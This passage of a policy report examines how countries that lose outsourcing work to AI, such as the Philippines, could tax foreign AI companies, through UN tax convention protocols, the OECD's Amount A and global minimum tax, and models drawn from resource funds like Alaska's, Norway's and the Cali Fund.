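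The United States left the talks in February 2025 and has said it will reject and oppose the results. Its absence is a bigger problem for taxing AI than for taxing most other services, because the leading labs are American. The Philippines has had a tax treaty with the United States since 1982. The treaty generally lets the Philippines tax an American company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. A protocol that the United States has not joined cannot change that treaty.

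The Philippines might have a better chance of taxing the payments if the American lab sold through a subsidiary in a country that did join. Ireland is the obvious candidate, but in Nairobi it spoke for all 27 EU members and asked for protocols to be optional. It also wanted no country to have to change its existing commitments unless it had explicitly agreed to, according to Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running updates on the talks.

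### The Nairobi session

The Nairobi session opened on 30 November 2026 and is due to end on 10 December. On 16 November, the UN published a revised draft of the Framework Convention, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The center found that the revision met some countries' demands but left several of the most important questions open. Because the revision was to the umbrella agreement, it did not fill in the services protocol's rates.

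The umbrella agreement could still affect taxes on AI. The services protocol's rule on existing treaties can't be settled until article 21 of the Convention is decided. Under the July draft of that article, existing treaty rights would continue, but countries would have to take steps to bring their treaties into line with the Convention. If one country asked to renegotiate, the other would have to do so in good faith. This would help a claimant country start negotiations, but the country could not force its partner to accept a new tax.

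On the fourth and fifth days in Nairobi, delegates discussed harmful tax practices, disputes and the exchange of information between tax authorities. Several European countries again defended existing OECD arrangements, while the African Group asked for stronger obligations. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) says negotiators have three more sessions in 2027 before the texts go to the General Assembly that September. Countries would then have to ratify the protocol, and the July draft does not specify how many must do so before it takes effect. A finance ministry should not expect money from it before 2028.

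### Why these taxes miss the lost exports

Even a complete and widely ratified protocol would not cover the Manila centre's case, in which a payment between two American companies replaced the centre's contract. The amount a country collects would depend on how much AI it buys, which may have little to do with how many jobs it has lost.

The imaginary country that lost 25,000 outsourcing jobs to AI also lost about $33 million a year in taxes on wages and spending, while its local firms paid $50 million for foreign AI. A 5% withholding tax on those purchases would raise $2.5 million, and article 12B would raise $750,000 at a 20% profit margin. The country would have to buy $660 million of foreign AI a year for a 5% withholding tax to replace the lost taxes.

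The taxes can still raise useful revenue, but a government cannot present them as compensation for lost exports. It would need another way to draw on the American client's saving.

### What service exporters could lose

Claimant countries sell services, so a broad right to tax services in the customer's country could also cost them money. Suppose Germany joined the protocol and charged a 5% withholding tax on the $1,000,000 that a German airline pays a Manila call centre. Germany would collect $50,000. The centre's 14% surplus would be $140,000, on which it would owe the Philippines $35,000 at a 25% rate.

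The Philippines would have to credit the German tax up to $35,000, so it would collect nothing from the centre's profit. The centre would bear the other $15,000. If the centre were in an economic zone and paid no Philippine tax on its profit, it would have nothing to credit the German tax against and would bear the full $50,000, more than a third of its surplus. Under the net option, with a formula like article 12B's and a 25% rate, Germany would collect only $10,500.

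Customers outside North America buy 30–35% of Philippine outsourcing, roughly $12–14 billion a year. If all their governments joined and charged 5%, they would collect $600–700 million a year. That is an upper limit, since many will not join and some suppliers would choose the net option. But the Philippines would have to buy at least $12 billion of foreign AI a year to collect the same amount from its own 5% tax.

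This risk depends heavily on the order of the tests. If the place where people perform a service always took priority, the call centre's income would arise in the Philippines, and Germany could not tax it. The customer's country could still tax automated services, which have a separate article. That combination would suit the Philippines very well, but it would not suit African countries that import professional services. People perform those services, often abroad, so the income would often arise outside the importing country. The Economic Commission for Africa wants African countries to be able to tax foreign providers of professional, technical and management services.

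ICTD thinks that countries that export more services than they import have the weakest direct reasons to sign the protocol. They could still gain from lower rates, fewer disputes and the option of being taxed on net income where their current treaties allow only gross taxation. India exports $246 billion of technology a year but still sides with the African Group against broad opt-outs. Its largest customer, the United States, is outside the talks, so the protocol would put only part of this export income at risk.

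### Wossnig's model of a country that imports AI

These taxes would raise modest sums today. Wossnig's June 2026 model covers a future in which a foreign company owns the AI that does most cognitive work. It simulates 2,000 people over 600 periods and tracks every payment and asset, so that one party's payment is always another's income. Wossnig takes the customer country to be Britain and the AI owner's country to be the United States or China.

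In the model, robots gradually take over routine work, and AI takes over cognitive work. Competition drives down the profit from robots and computers because anyone can buy more of them. The AI company can keep charging more than its costs because others cannot easily copy its AI model and reputation. Wossnig sets this extra profit, or rent, at a quarter of the value produced in cognitive work, which comes to about 13% of the country's output. Local firms pay the rent abroad as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profit, so the ordinary corporate tax does not cover it.

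| Tax in the model | Revenue as a share of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners own at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporate tax only | 0.0% | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10% digital services tax on AI | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the licence fee, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

Wossnig finds that if the country does not tax the licence fee, the AI company uses the money to buy local businesses and ends up with most of the country's capital (last column). The withholding tax slows this the most. It also reduces inequality the most, because the government pays the revenue to residents in equal amounts. Moving the AI company's servers into the country makes almost no difference in the long run, because the rent comes from owning the model.

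The model supports taxing AI where customers are, but the similar revenue from the last two taxes is little evidence of which is better. A 30% tax on a fee worth 13% of output necessarily raises about 4% of output. The digital services tax raises nearly as much at a third of the rate because it applies to all the value that AI produces, which is almost three times the fee. Both rates are far above current practice. Britain's digital services tax is 2%, and Wossnig notes that treaties commonly cap withholding taxes on royalties at rates from the low single digits to the mid-teens.

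The result on ownership depends on the strong assumption that there is no trade in goods in this version, so foreigners can spend their income from the country only on its assets. If they bought its exports instead, the country would still lose the income but might keep its businesses. For this reason, Wossnig treats 69% as one end of a range. The rent stays at about 13% of output under every tax in the table, so in these runs the AI company does not respond to the tax by charging more.

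Wossnig is clear that a rent of 13% of output is a guess about a mature industry. In the Philippines it would be about $60 billion a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together had worldwide revenue of $27 billion, before costs, in the third quarter of 2026. Strong competition from open-weight models could keep the rent much smaller, but Wossnig also considers cases where it grows to a quarter of output or more. Wossnig's economic model does not include a country whose own service exports disappear, so it is better evidence about taxing AI purchases than about compensating the Philippines for lost contracts.

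### American retaliation

The US government has repeatedly threatened countries that tax American digital companies. It approved tariffs on French goods in 2020 over France's digital services tax, but suspended them before they took effect. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. That August, Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes with new tariffs and limits on American chip exports. A claimant country that depends on American AI would have to take the threat about chips seriously.

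India's experience is the most relevant because India also sells outsourced services to the United States. In 2016 it introduced an "equalisation levy" of 6% on payments to foreign companies for online advertising, and in 2020 it added a 2% levy on foreign companies' online sales. The US Trade Representative found the 2% levy discriminatory. In June 2021 it announced 25% tariffs on some Indian goods but suspended them immediately, then dropped them that November when India agreed to move towards the OECD's plan.

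India abolished the 2% levy in August 2024 and the 6% levy in April 2025, when it was trying to avoid new American tariffs. By the end of August 2025, the United States had still raised its tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of which was a penalty for buying Russian oil. But Britain kept its 2% tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025. Retaliation is a serious risk, but it does not always follow when a country keeps its tax, and repeal does not guarantee good treatment.

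Claimant countries have an unusual amount to lose from retaliation. North American customers buy about $27 billion of Philippine outsourcing a year. On the earlier assumptions about wages and tax rates, those sales produce about $1.8 billion in taxes. A digital services tax that raised $6 million would reduce total tax revenue if retaliation cut the sales by more than about a third of one percent. American politicians have already proposed a measure that could do far more damage, the HIRE Act, which would put a 25% tax on payments for foreign services.

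VAT is the safest of the four taxes because it applies equally to local and foreign suppliers, although Trump has complained about foreign VAT too. It would also raise the most in the $200 million case. A cautious finance ministry could start by properly collecting VAT on AI subscriptions, and wait to tax the labs' income until other countries are ready to act with it. But the country's own citizens would then pay most of the tax, rather than the AI companies.

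## Using the OECD's profit-sharing plan and global minimum tax

A country that taxes American AI companies on its own risks American tariffs. In 2021, more than 135 countries backed two joint plans for taxing multinationals. They negotiated in the Inclusive Framework, a forum of the OECD. The OECD's own members are mostly rich countries, but the forum also includes many developing ones. One plan, Amount A, would give customers' countries part of the largest companies' profits, but has never taken effect. The other, the global minimum tax, raises a large multinational's tax rate to at least 15% in each country where it earns a profit, and dozens of countries already apply it. For now, a claimant country can collect money only through the minimum tax, and mainly from outsourcing companies rather than AI companies.

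### How Amount A would divide profits

The OECD's profit-sharing plan covers groups with worldwide revenue above €20 billion (about $23 billion) and profit above 10% of revenue, according to *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (OECD, 2023). It leaves out mining and oil companies, regulated banks and defence firms. Countries would still tax profit up to 10% of revenue under existing rules. Customers' countries could tax a quarter of the profit above that, divided among them in proportion to sales.

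Suppose an AI group has revenue of $40 billion and profit of $8 billion. Its excess profit, the part above a 10% margin, would be $4 billion, and customers' countries could tax $1 billion of it. A claimant country with 0.5% of the group's sales could tax $5 million of that. At a 25% tax rate, it would collect $1.25 million.

A 3% digital services tax on that country's $200 million of purchases would raise $6 million. But countries that joined Amount A would have to give up such taxes, even on companies too small for Amount A to cover. At a 25% tax rate, Amount A would raise the same $6 million only if the group's profit margin were 58%. A country that already collects a digital services tax could therefore lose revenue by joining, though it would face less risk of retaliation.

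Small countries would qualify easily, because a group needs only €1 million of sales in a country to be taxed there, or €250,000 if the country's GDP is below €40 billion. If a group cannot tell where some of its final customers are, it would allocate the profit from those customers to lower-income countries, up to 5% of the total.

The profit threshold is the bigger obstacle to taxing AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have more than enough revenue to qualify, but both still have operating losses. Amount A also takes past losses into account, so a lab might owe nothing for some time after it became profitable.

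At NVIDIA's latest quarterly rate, about $66 billion of its annual profit could be taxed in its customers' countries under the profit-sharing plan. But the rules assign sales to the countries where the final customers use the product, so a country with few data centres could tax little of that profit.

The OECD (2023) estimated that Amount A would have reallocated $204.6 billion of profit from 106 groups in 2021 and raised $17.4–31.7 billion in extra tax worldwide. About 70% of the reallocated taxing rights would have come from investment hubs, countries with very large foreign investment relative to their economies. Low-income countries would have gained most relative to the corporate tax they already collect. These estimates predate the AI boom, and NVIDIA's $66 billion alone is about a third of the $204.6 billion estimated for 2021.

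### Why Amount A stalled

At least 30 countries must ratify the treaty before it can take effect, including the home countries of at least 60% of the groups it covers. To measure that 60%, the treaty divides 1,000 points among countries and requires 600. The United States has 486, according to OECD Pillars' *OECD releases Pillar One Amount A Multilateral Convention*. The other countries have 514 combined, so the treaty cannot take effect without the United States.

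Negotiations on the treaty were in trouble before Donald Trump returned to office. In May 2024, the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said the United States would not sign until India and China settled a dispute about Amount B, a simplified way to calculate the profit from routine marketing and distribution within a multinational. She called India "a holdout", according to EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2024). That June, one country blocked adoption of the treaty text, partly because there was still no agreement on Amount B, according to the OECD's *Pillar One Update from the Co-Chairs of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS*, which does not name the country.

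In January 2025, Trump suspended American participation. A year later his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "constructive dialogue" on digital taxation, but Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) doubts that the United States will ever agree to give other countries taxing rights over its most successful companies.

Talks have resumed but are at an early stage. In May 2026, the G7 countries said they expected a "shared understanding" of the problem by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End* (2026). In October, members of the Inclusive Framework asked the OECD to draw up a plan for continuing the work, as Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy* reported. A finance ministry should therefore not budget for any revenue from Amount A.

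### Who collects the global minimum tax

The minimum tax covers multinationals with annual revenue above €750 million (about $870 million). The tax depends on where a group reports its profit, not on where its customers are.

Suppose a group reports $100 million of profit in a claimant country and pays 5% tax there, or $5 million. The 15% minimum would be $15 million, so the group owes a top-up tax of $10 million, ignoring an allowance for payroll and physical assets.

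The claimant country has the first right to the $10 million, but only if it has a domestic top-up tax that meets the OECD's standards. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect the money. If that country has no such tax either, other countries where the group operates can divide the $10 million according to the group's staff and physical assets in each.

A government that offers a tax holiday but has no domestic top-up tax may be giving revenue to another government. For example, the outsourcing and consulting company Accenture has its parent company in Ireland. If Accenture paid less than 15% in tax on its Philippine profit and the Philippines did not collect the difference, Ireland could.

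Bruegel counted 46 jurisdictions with a domestic top-up tax in January 2026. Neither India nor the Philippines had enacted one by mid-2025. An OECD official quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Makes Case for Developing Countries to Adopt Minimum Tax* (2026) said developing countries should want the tax because it raises revenue and gives them a chance to rethink their tax incentives.

### The American exemption

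The Trump administration objected to other countries collecting top-up taxes on American groups. Congress considered heavy taxes on the American income of companies and investors from countries that did so, but dropped the idea in June 2025 after the G7 agreed to a compromise. In January 2026, the 147 members of the Inclusive Framework adopted the resulting "side-by-side" agreement, which applies to financial years starting in 2026 or later.

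Groups with an American parent company no longer owe top-up taxes to the parent countries of their subsidiaries or to other countries where they operate, but they still owe a host country's own top-up tax. The table shows who can collect the $10 million under the new rules.

| Claimant country's choice | Group with an Irish parent | Group with an American parent |
|---|---|---|
| It has a domestic top-up tax | The claimant country | The claimant country |
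| It has no domestic top-up tax | Ireland | Nobody, though the United States may collect some tax under its own rules |

The United States applies a minimum tax of 12.6–14% to its companies' combined foreign profits, rather than to their profits in each country. Milin and Georges give an example in *The OECD’s “Side-by-Side” System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax* of a company that earns $100 in each of two countries and pays $20 of tax in one and nothing in the other. A 15% minimum on combined profits would add $10 of tax, while a 15% minimum in each country would add $15. If the company paid $30 in the first country, the combined minimum would add nothing. An American outsourcing group could use high taxes in one country to offset a tax holiday in the Philippines.

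The exemption also removed a possible way for other countries to tax AI companies. Suppose an American technology group paid less than 15% tax on its US profit because of tax credits. Suppose also that, of the group's staff and physical assets in countries able to collect the top-up tax, India had 20% of the staff and 5% of the assets. Without the exemption, India would have received 12.5% of the top-up tax, even though the group reported the profit in the United States.

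The exemption depends on the United States keeping a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and adequate minimum taxes. The Inclusive Framework will review the system by 2029. Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax* reported that the United States was the only country with an exempt regime at the time, but suggested that China, India and Brazil might apply. If India qualified, its large software companies would also escape most foreign top-up taxes, though not those charged by the countries where they operate.

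### How much the minimum tax raises

Estimates of the tax's revenue differ partly because some leave out the American exemption. Dawn's *Where the global minimum corporate tax deal stands now* (2026) gives two older figures. The latest OECD estimate comes from EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2026), and the figure for 2024 comes from Michel's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (2026).

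| Estimate | Revenue a year | Includes the American exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| Original expectation | About $150 billion | No |
| Later OECD estimate | $192 billion | No |
| OECD estimate of July 2026 | $91–155 billion | Yes |
| OECD estimate for 2024, the first year | $91–126 billion | No, because it had not started |

Besides the exemption, the OECD's new estimate reflects updated data, an updated model and more generous rules for tax incentives, so the drop from $192 billion does not measure the cost of the exemption. The new estimate equals 3.2–5.4% of the world's corporate tax revenue. Michel, an opponent of the tax, argues that the first-year revenue is small for such a complicated system.

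The OECD (2026) expects the global minimum tax to reduce profit shifting by 22.6–44.6%. It found no evidence that affected companies cut investment or employment in the first year. This is only mildly reassuring for the Philippines, because the study looked at whole multinational groups. A group that moved 1,000 jobs from Manila to another country would show no loss of employment.

### Why Ireland and the tax havens gained

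Some of the clearest winners from the minimum tax are places where multinationals already report large profits. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect substantial windfalls, and Ireland is also gaining, according to Financial Times reporting quoted in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026). Guernsey's treasury lead said fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of the higher tax.

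These gains result from the order in which countries can collect the top-up tax. If an AI company reports the profit from its Philippine customers in Ireland, Ireland has the first right to any top-up tax on it. If the company reports the profit in the United States, the Philippines still gets nothing.

Defenders of the tax reply that its purpose was never to redistribute money between countries. The International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* describes the aim as limiting tax competition and stopping multinationals from shifting profit to low-tax countries. The tax columnist Andrew Leahey, also quoted by Speck, argues that people should judge the tax by whether multinationals pay more tax overall and have less reason to shift profit.

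By that standard, the tax can help claimant countries even when they don't collect it. Suppose a group can move $1 million of profit from a country with a 25% tax rate to one with no tax. The move saves $250,000 without a minimum tax but only $100,000 with a 15% minimum, so the group has less reason to move the profit.

Critics want a system that does redistribute taxing rights. Tax Justice Network's *OECD collapse will lock in countries’ tax losses to US firms* calls for taxing multinationals where they employ workers and make sales. Counting workers would help the Philippines and India as long as multinationals employ many people there, but the two countries' share of taxable profits would shrink as AI replaced those employees.

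### What a claimant country can collect from outsourcing firms

A domestic top-up tax would raise money if large multinationals own outsourcing centres that pay little tax. It would not apply to an independent Philippine company with no foreign operations or a multinational below the €750 million threshold.

Suppose a large multinational owns a Manila centre with $100 million of revenue and a full tax holiday. At the average shares in the Philippine survey, the centre pays $44 million in wages and makes $14 million in profit. The minimum tax exempts profit equal to 10% of payroll at first, falling to 5% over ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Tax Proposals Addressing Profit Shifting* (2026). At 5%, the exempt profit is $2.2 million. The government would collect 15% of the remaining $11.8 million, or $1.77 million, and slightly less if the centre owned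 substantial equipment.

The imaginary country that lost 25,000 jobs to AI still has 1,020,000 outsourcing workers, who bring in about $20.5 billion a year. If centres like this one earned a quarter of that, a domestic top-up tax would raise about $91 million, almost three times the $33 million in tax revenue the country lost to AI. The quarter is a guess, and centres that already pay some tax would owe less. Still, $91 million is far more than the $2.5 million that a 5% withholding tax on the country's purchases of foreign AI would raise.

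The money would come from the industry that AI threatens, so the government must consider whether the tax would drive companies away. A group with an Irish parent has little reason to leave, because Ireland would otherwise collect the same top-up. An American group may pay more tax overall, unless it already owes the American minimum tax on those profits. In that case it can subtract the top-up tax from its American bill, and the US treasury bears much of the cost.

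That cost could be large across all countries. Before the side-by-side agreement, Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the United States could lose $175 billion over nine years as other countries adopted the minimum tax. The Congressional Research Service notes, however, that less profit shifting could reduce or reverse the loss. The United States seems less likely to retaliate against host countries' top-up taxes than against a digital services tax, because it accepted top-up taxes in the agreement.

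Under the new rules on incentives, claimant countries can also offer tax credits tied to spending on wages, which count as tax paid under the minimum tax, up to 5.5% of payroll. For the Manila centre, the limit is $2.42 million. At a 15% tax rate, the centre would owe $2.1 million, so a wage credit could cancel the whole bill without triggering a top-up. An ordinary tax holiday would not qualify, because it depends on profit instead of spending.

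A wage credit has an advantage over a tax holiday when AI threatens jobs, because a centre that replaces its staff loses the credit. But a country that offers the credit gives up the revenue that the top-up tax would have raised. Bruegel warns that the new rules could put developing countries under renewed pressure to offer incentives, and call-centre countries could easily start competing over wage credits.

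A domestic top-up tax can also capture some AI gains if the outsourcing centre itself adopts the technology. Suppose the centre in the invented contract is owned by a large multinational, has a full tax holiday and makes $140,000 of profit. The top-up tax is $17,700. If the American client replaces 60% of the work with AI, the centre's profit falls to $56,000 and the tax to about $7,100. If the centre automates the work itself and keeps an extra $150,000 as profit, the tax rises to about $29,600. The owner could avoid some of that tax by charging the centre high fees for the AI system, so the tax authority would need to check those fees closely.

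## Learning from shared resource funds and international levies

None of the taxes considered so far would apply to the American client's saving in the hypothetical contract. A common fund could instead pay countries whether or not they have a taxpayer to assess. Governments have set up shared funds and levies for oil, seabed minerals and genetic data. Those that have paid out large sums all depend on a government's claim to a particular territory.

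| Scheme | Who owns the asset | What triggers payment | Who pays | Who receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska Permanent Fund | The state of Alaska | Oil and mineral production | Extraction companies | Alaska's government and residents | $1,000 a person in 2025 |
| Norway's oil fund | The Norwegian state | Petroleum income | Oil companies, and the state's own oil holdings | Norway's national budget | About 3% of the fund a year |
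| Timor Sea treaties | Australia and Timor-Leste both claimed it | Oil and gas production | Oil companies | Both governments | More than $20 billion to Timor-Leste |
| Article 82 of the law of the sea | The coastal state | A site's sixth year of production | The coastal state | Members of the treaty | Nothing |
| International seabed | Humanity as a whole | Commercial mining | Mining companies | Members of the treaty | Nothing |
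| Cali Fund | Countries claim the organisms, but the data is open | Commercial use of genetic data | Companies that choose to | Developing countries and Indigenous peoples | $7,085 |

### Alaska and Norway

Alaska owns the oil under its state land, including the Prudhoe Bay field, and companies pay the state royalties to extract it. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that puts at least 25% of the state's mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar income into a permanent fund, according to the ballot summary reproduced by Commonwealth North (2026), an Alaskan policy forum. The state may spend the fund's investment income but not its principal. The fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, according to APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages it.

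Each year the legislature can withdraw up to 5% of the fund's average value over the first five of the previous six fiscal years, according to APFC's *Alaska’s Largest Renewable Financial Resource*. Using an average protects the budget from a sudden fall in the markets. The withdrawal for fiscal year 2027 is $4.0 billion, or about 4.4% of the June balance. The share is below 5% because the average includes years when the fund was smaller. These withdrawals provide more than 60% of the state's unrestricted general revenue, according to a Business Wire release.

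Residents receive part of the withdrawal as a dividend, which was $1,000 a person in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that a formula used to set the amount, but lawmakers came to see it as unaffordable and now set the amount in budget negotiations. With about 600,000 recipients, a $1,000 dividend costs about $600 million, or 15% of a $4.0 billion withdrawal. The dividend is popular and its recipients can vote, yet it still competes with schools and other public services for funding. A foreign recipient would have a weaker position in the same negotiations.

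The Norwegian state owns the petroleum under its continental shelf. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and owns stakes in many fields and about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor. The net income goes into the Government Pension Fund Global, which was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025. Under Norway's budget rule, the government can spend the fund's expected real return, about 3% a year. That is about $60 billion a year, or almost $11,000 for each person in Norway. The government spends it on public services and pays no cash dividend.

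Neither fund is required to pay foreigners. Alaskans qualify for the dividend by living in Alaska and intending to stay, and Norway's fund supports Norway's budget. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up gas prices in 2022, Norway's petroleum income rose to about 1.3 trillion kroner, more than four times the previous year's. Critics elsewhere in Europe thought Norway should share the windfall. In 2023 Norway promised Ukraine 75 billion kroner in aid over five years, an amount it set itself. This equaled about 6% of the 2022 income, and Norway later promised more.

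Norway's fund shows one way to obtain a share of AI profits without a treaty. It invests only abroad, and in 2025 it owned a little over 1% of NVIDIA. One percent of NVIDIA's operating income, annualized from its latest quarter, is about $3 billion. But Norway had to buy the shares, at a price that already reflected much of the profit investors expected. A country that has just lost export income would struggle to do the same.

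### The Timor Sea

Australia and Timor-Leste, one of the poorest countries in Asia, both claimed oil and gas fields in the sea between them. On the day Timor-Leste became independent in 2002, the two governments signed a treaty that created a joint petroleum area and gave Timor-Leste 90% of the public revenue from it.

The treaty assigned only 20.1% of Greater Sunrise, the largest undeveloped field, to the joint area, so Timor-Leste would have received 90% of that 20.1%, or about 18% of the field's public revenue. A 2006 treaty raised its share to 50%, and in return Timor-Leste agreed not to pursue its boundary claims for 50 years.

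Timor-Leste later accused Australia of bugging its government offices during the negotiations. In 2016 Timor-Leste began a conciliation under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Australia had to take part, although the conciliators could only make recommendations. In 2018 the two countries agreed on a permanent boundary and on Timor-Leste's share of the public revenue from Greater Sunrise, which is 70% if a pipeline takes the gas to Timor-Leste and 80% if it goes to Australia. No company has produced gas from the field yet.

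The rise from 18% to at least 70% probably owed more to bargaining power than to generosity. Timor-Leste had a plausible legal claim to the seabed, and oil companies are reluctant to spend billions of dollars on a field while two governments dispute who can license it. Australia therefore needed an agreement too. An AI lab in California needs no licence from the Philippines to replace a Manila call centre, so the Philippines can't hold up the work in the same way.

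The arrangement also divided the money between two possible owners. A third country had no claim, however poor it was.

### Article 82 of the law of the sea

The Convention on the Law of the Sea comes closer to a levy for the whole world. A coastal state has exclusive rights to the minerals on its continental shelf up to 200 nautical miles from shore, and further out if the shelf continues. Under article 82, it must share part of the value of what it extracts beyond 200 miles.

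Article 82 was part of a compromise. In the negotiations, which ended in 1982, countries with broad continental shelves wanted rights to the whole shelf, while others wanted everything beyond 200 miles to belong to humanity. The countries with broad shelves got the rights to the minerals and agreed to make the payments in return.

No payment is due for a site's first five years of production. The rate is 1% of the value or volume of production in the sixth year, rises by one percentage point a year to 7% in the twelfth, and then stays there. The table applies the rule to a site with production worth $1 billion a year. In the last column, production instead falls by 10% a year after the fifth year, as it might in an ageing oil field.

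| Year of production | Rate | Payment with steady production | Payment with falling production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| 6 | 1% | $10 million | $9 million |
| 7 | 2% | $20 million | $16 million |
| 8 | 3% | $30 million | $22 million |
| 9 | 4% | $40 million | $26 million |
| 10 | 5% | $50 million | $30 million |
| 11 | 6% | $60 million | $32 million |
| 12 | 7% | $70 million | $33 million |
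| Total | | $280 million | $168 million |

After 20 years of steady production, the payments would total $840 million, or 4.2% of the $20 billion produced. Because the charge is on production, a company can't reduce it by reporting a lower profit. The coastal state owes the money and can decide whether to recover it from the company.

A developing country owes nothing on a mineral if it imports more of that mineral than it exports. Resources that the operator uses in extraction don't count as production. The payments go through the International Seabed Authority, which must divide them fairly among the treaty's members, with particular attention to the least developed and landlocked countries. Malawi is both, so its government would have a stronger claim than that of the Philippines, which is neither.

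No country has made a payment, because no site has reached its sixth year of production. Bay du Nord, an oil project about 500 kilometres off Newfoundland, is one likely candidate. If it started producing in 2031, Canada would first owe money for 2036, more than half a century after countries adopted the rule.

Copying this schedule for AI would be a mistake. Oil fields can produce for decades, but labs replace their leading models within months. If each new model counted as a new site, none would stay on sale long enough for its developer to owe anything. An AI levy would have to apply to a company's total revenue and start much sooner.

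### Mining the international seabed

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the minerals of the seabed beyond the continental shelves the "common heritage of mankind", which no country can claim. The International Seabed Authority licenses exploration on behalf of the treaty's members and is supposed to share the proceeds of mining among them. The arrangement writes the common-inheritance argument into law, but it has produced no revenue to share.

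The authority has issued about 30 exploration contracts but hasn't finished the rules for commercial mining, including how much companies would pay. It had aimed to adopt them in 2025. Its council met from 13 to 24 July 2026 and delayed the rules, Eco-Business reported in *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*.

One option in the negotiations has been a royalty of 2% of the metal's value in a mine's early years and 6% later. African governments have argued for higher payments. At 6%, a mine that produced $1 billion of metal a year would pay $60 million. Divided equally among the authority's roughly 170 members, that is about $350,000 each, before the authority's own costs. The authority's finance committee has studied formulas that favour poorer countries, as well as a global fund for ocean-related research and training.

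Meanwhile, the United States is preparing to license seabed mining on its own. It never joined the convention, and a 1980 law lets it permit American companies to mine in international waters. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up these permits. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that applied through its American subsidiary, expects a decision on its exploration licence and commercial mining permit by mid-December 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

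Conservation groups have sued the responsible agency for certifying the exploration application, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). They allege that the agency withheld documents the public should have been able to review. Even if they win, the court would be enforcing American procedural law, and other countries would gain no right to the mining revenue.

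In 1980 Congress expected to share some of the money from seabed mining, so it created a tax of about 0.75% of the minerals' market value and set the proceeds aside for payments under a future treaty. The tax expired in 1990 before anyone had mined commercially. In his order, Trump asked officials whether a new benefit-sharing mechanism would be feasible, but a company mining under an American permit would currently owe other countries nothing.

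The United States has also left the UN tax talks, and it could easily stay out of a treaty declaring AI a common inheritance. Such a treaty would have to take something from the private owners of AI models, whereas no country owned the seabed before the seabed treaty.

### The Cali Fund's rates and receipts

Genetic data resembles AI more closely than oil does, because people can copy it at almost no cost and use it anywhere. The Convention on Biological Diversity recognises a country's rights over the plants, animals and microbes on its territory. A company that wants to collect a plant may therefore need the country's consent and an agreement on compensation. But once a researcher has put the plant's genetic sequence in a public database, a company can download it and use it to develop a drug without the country's consent. Negotiators call such data "digital sequence information".

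Countries created the Cali Fund in 2024 to collect money from users of digital genetic sequence data. The Convention on Biological Diversity's founding decision, *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), sets an indicative contribution of 1% of a company's profit or 0.1% of its revenue. It applies to companies that exceed at least two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Public databases and universities do not have to pay. A company with $10 billion of revenue and $1.5 billion of profit would pay $15 million based on profit or $10 million based on revenue.

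The fund opened in February 2025. By 20 October 2026 it had received $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). Three companies had paid in: Prozomix of Britain gave $5,000, E-BIOM of Belgium $1,085 and TierraViva AI of Britain $1,000. Two others had promised a combined $3,571. The fund's designers had mentioned raising $1 billion a year.

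### Why companies have not paid

The main reason is that the decision says companies "should" contribute, and nobody can make them. Many African and Latin American governments wanted binding payments but did not get them. A company in one of the listed industries owes nothing if it uses no genetic data, directly or indirectly, and outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it does.

Dwyer (2025), in *Revealed*, used emails released under Britain's freedom of information law to show how large companies responded. British officials invited the drugmaker AstraZeneca to be an early contributor, but it replied that it was still assessing its position and later declined a meeting. GSK, another drugmaker, said it was waiting for clarification. Dwyer used the suggested rates to estimate that AstraZeneca could contribute £41–66 million a year and GSK £31–35 million.

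Some of the companies' objections are reasonable. They want to know how the fund will spend the money, and they worry about paying twice if a national government doesn't accept the fund's certificate as proof of payment. GSK had suggested charging companies a subscription fee based on their size to use the databases. But Britain's pharmaceutical trade association insisted that contributions stay voluntary, while warning that the fund was unlikely to attract significant contributors. A voluntary fund would probably struggle to overcome that problem, since any company that pays gives its competitors an advantage.

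Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI told AFP that the small receipts don't yet prove that the fund has failed. Governments could still require or reward contributions through national law. In a report for the British government, a consultancy estimated that a compulsory 1% levy on the profits of large British users would raise nearly £64 million, and found that it would harm competition and innovation less than a flat fee or a subscription. But Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet said no country had such incentives in law or was even discussing them.

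Countries met in Yerevan in October 2026 and agreed on all the main negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). The conference president had drafted a follow-up decision on genetic data, again titled *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*. The draft kept the rates indicative and let the fund issue certificates for a trial period. It also let the fund make payments before the next summit, in 2028, if it had raised $150 million, about 21,000 times its receipts so far.

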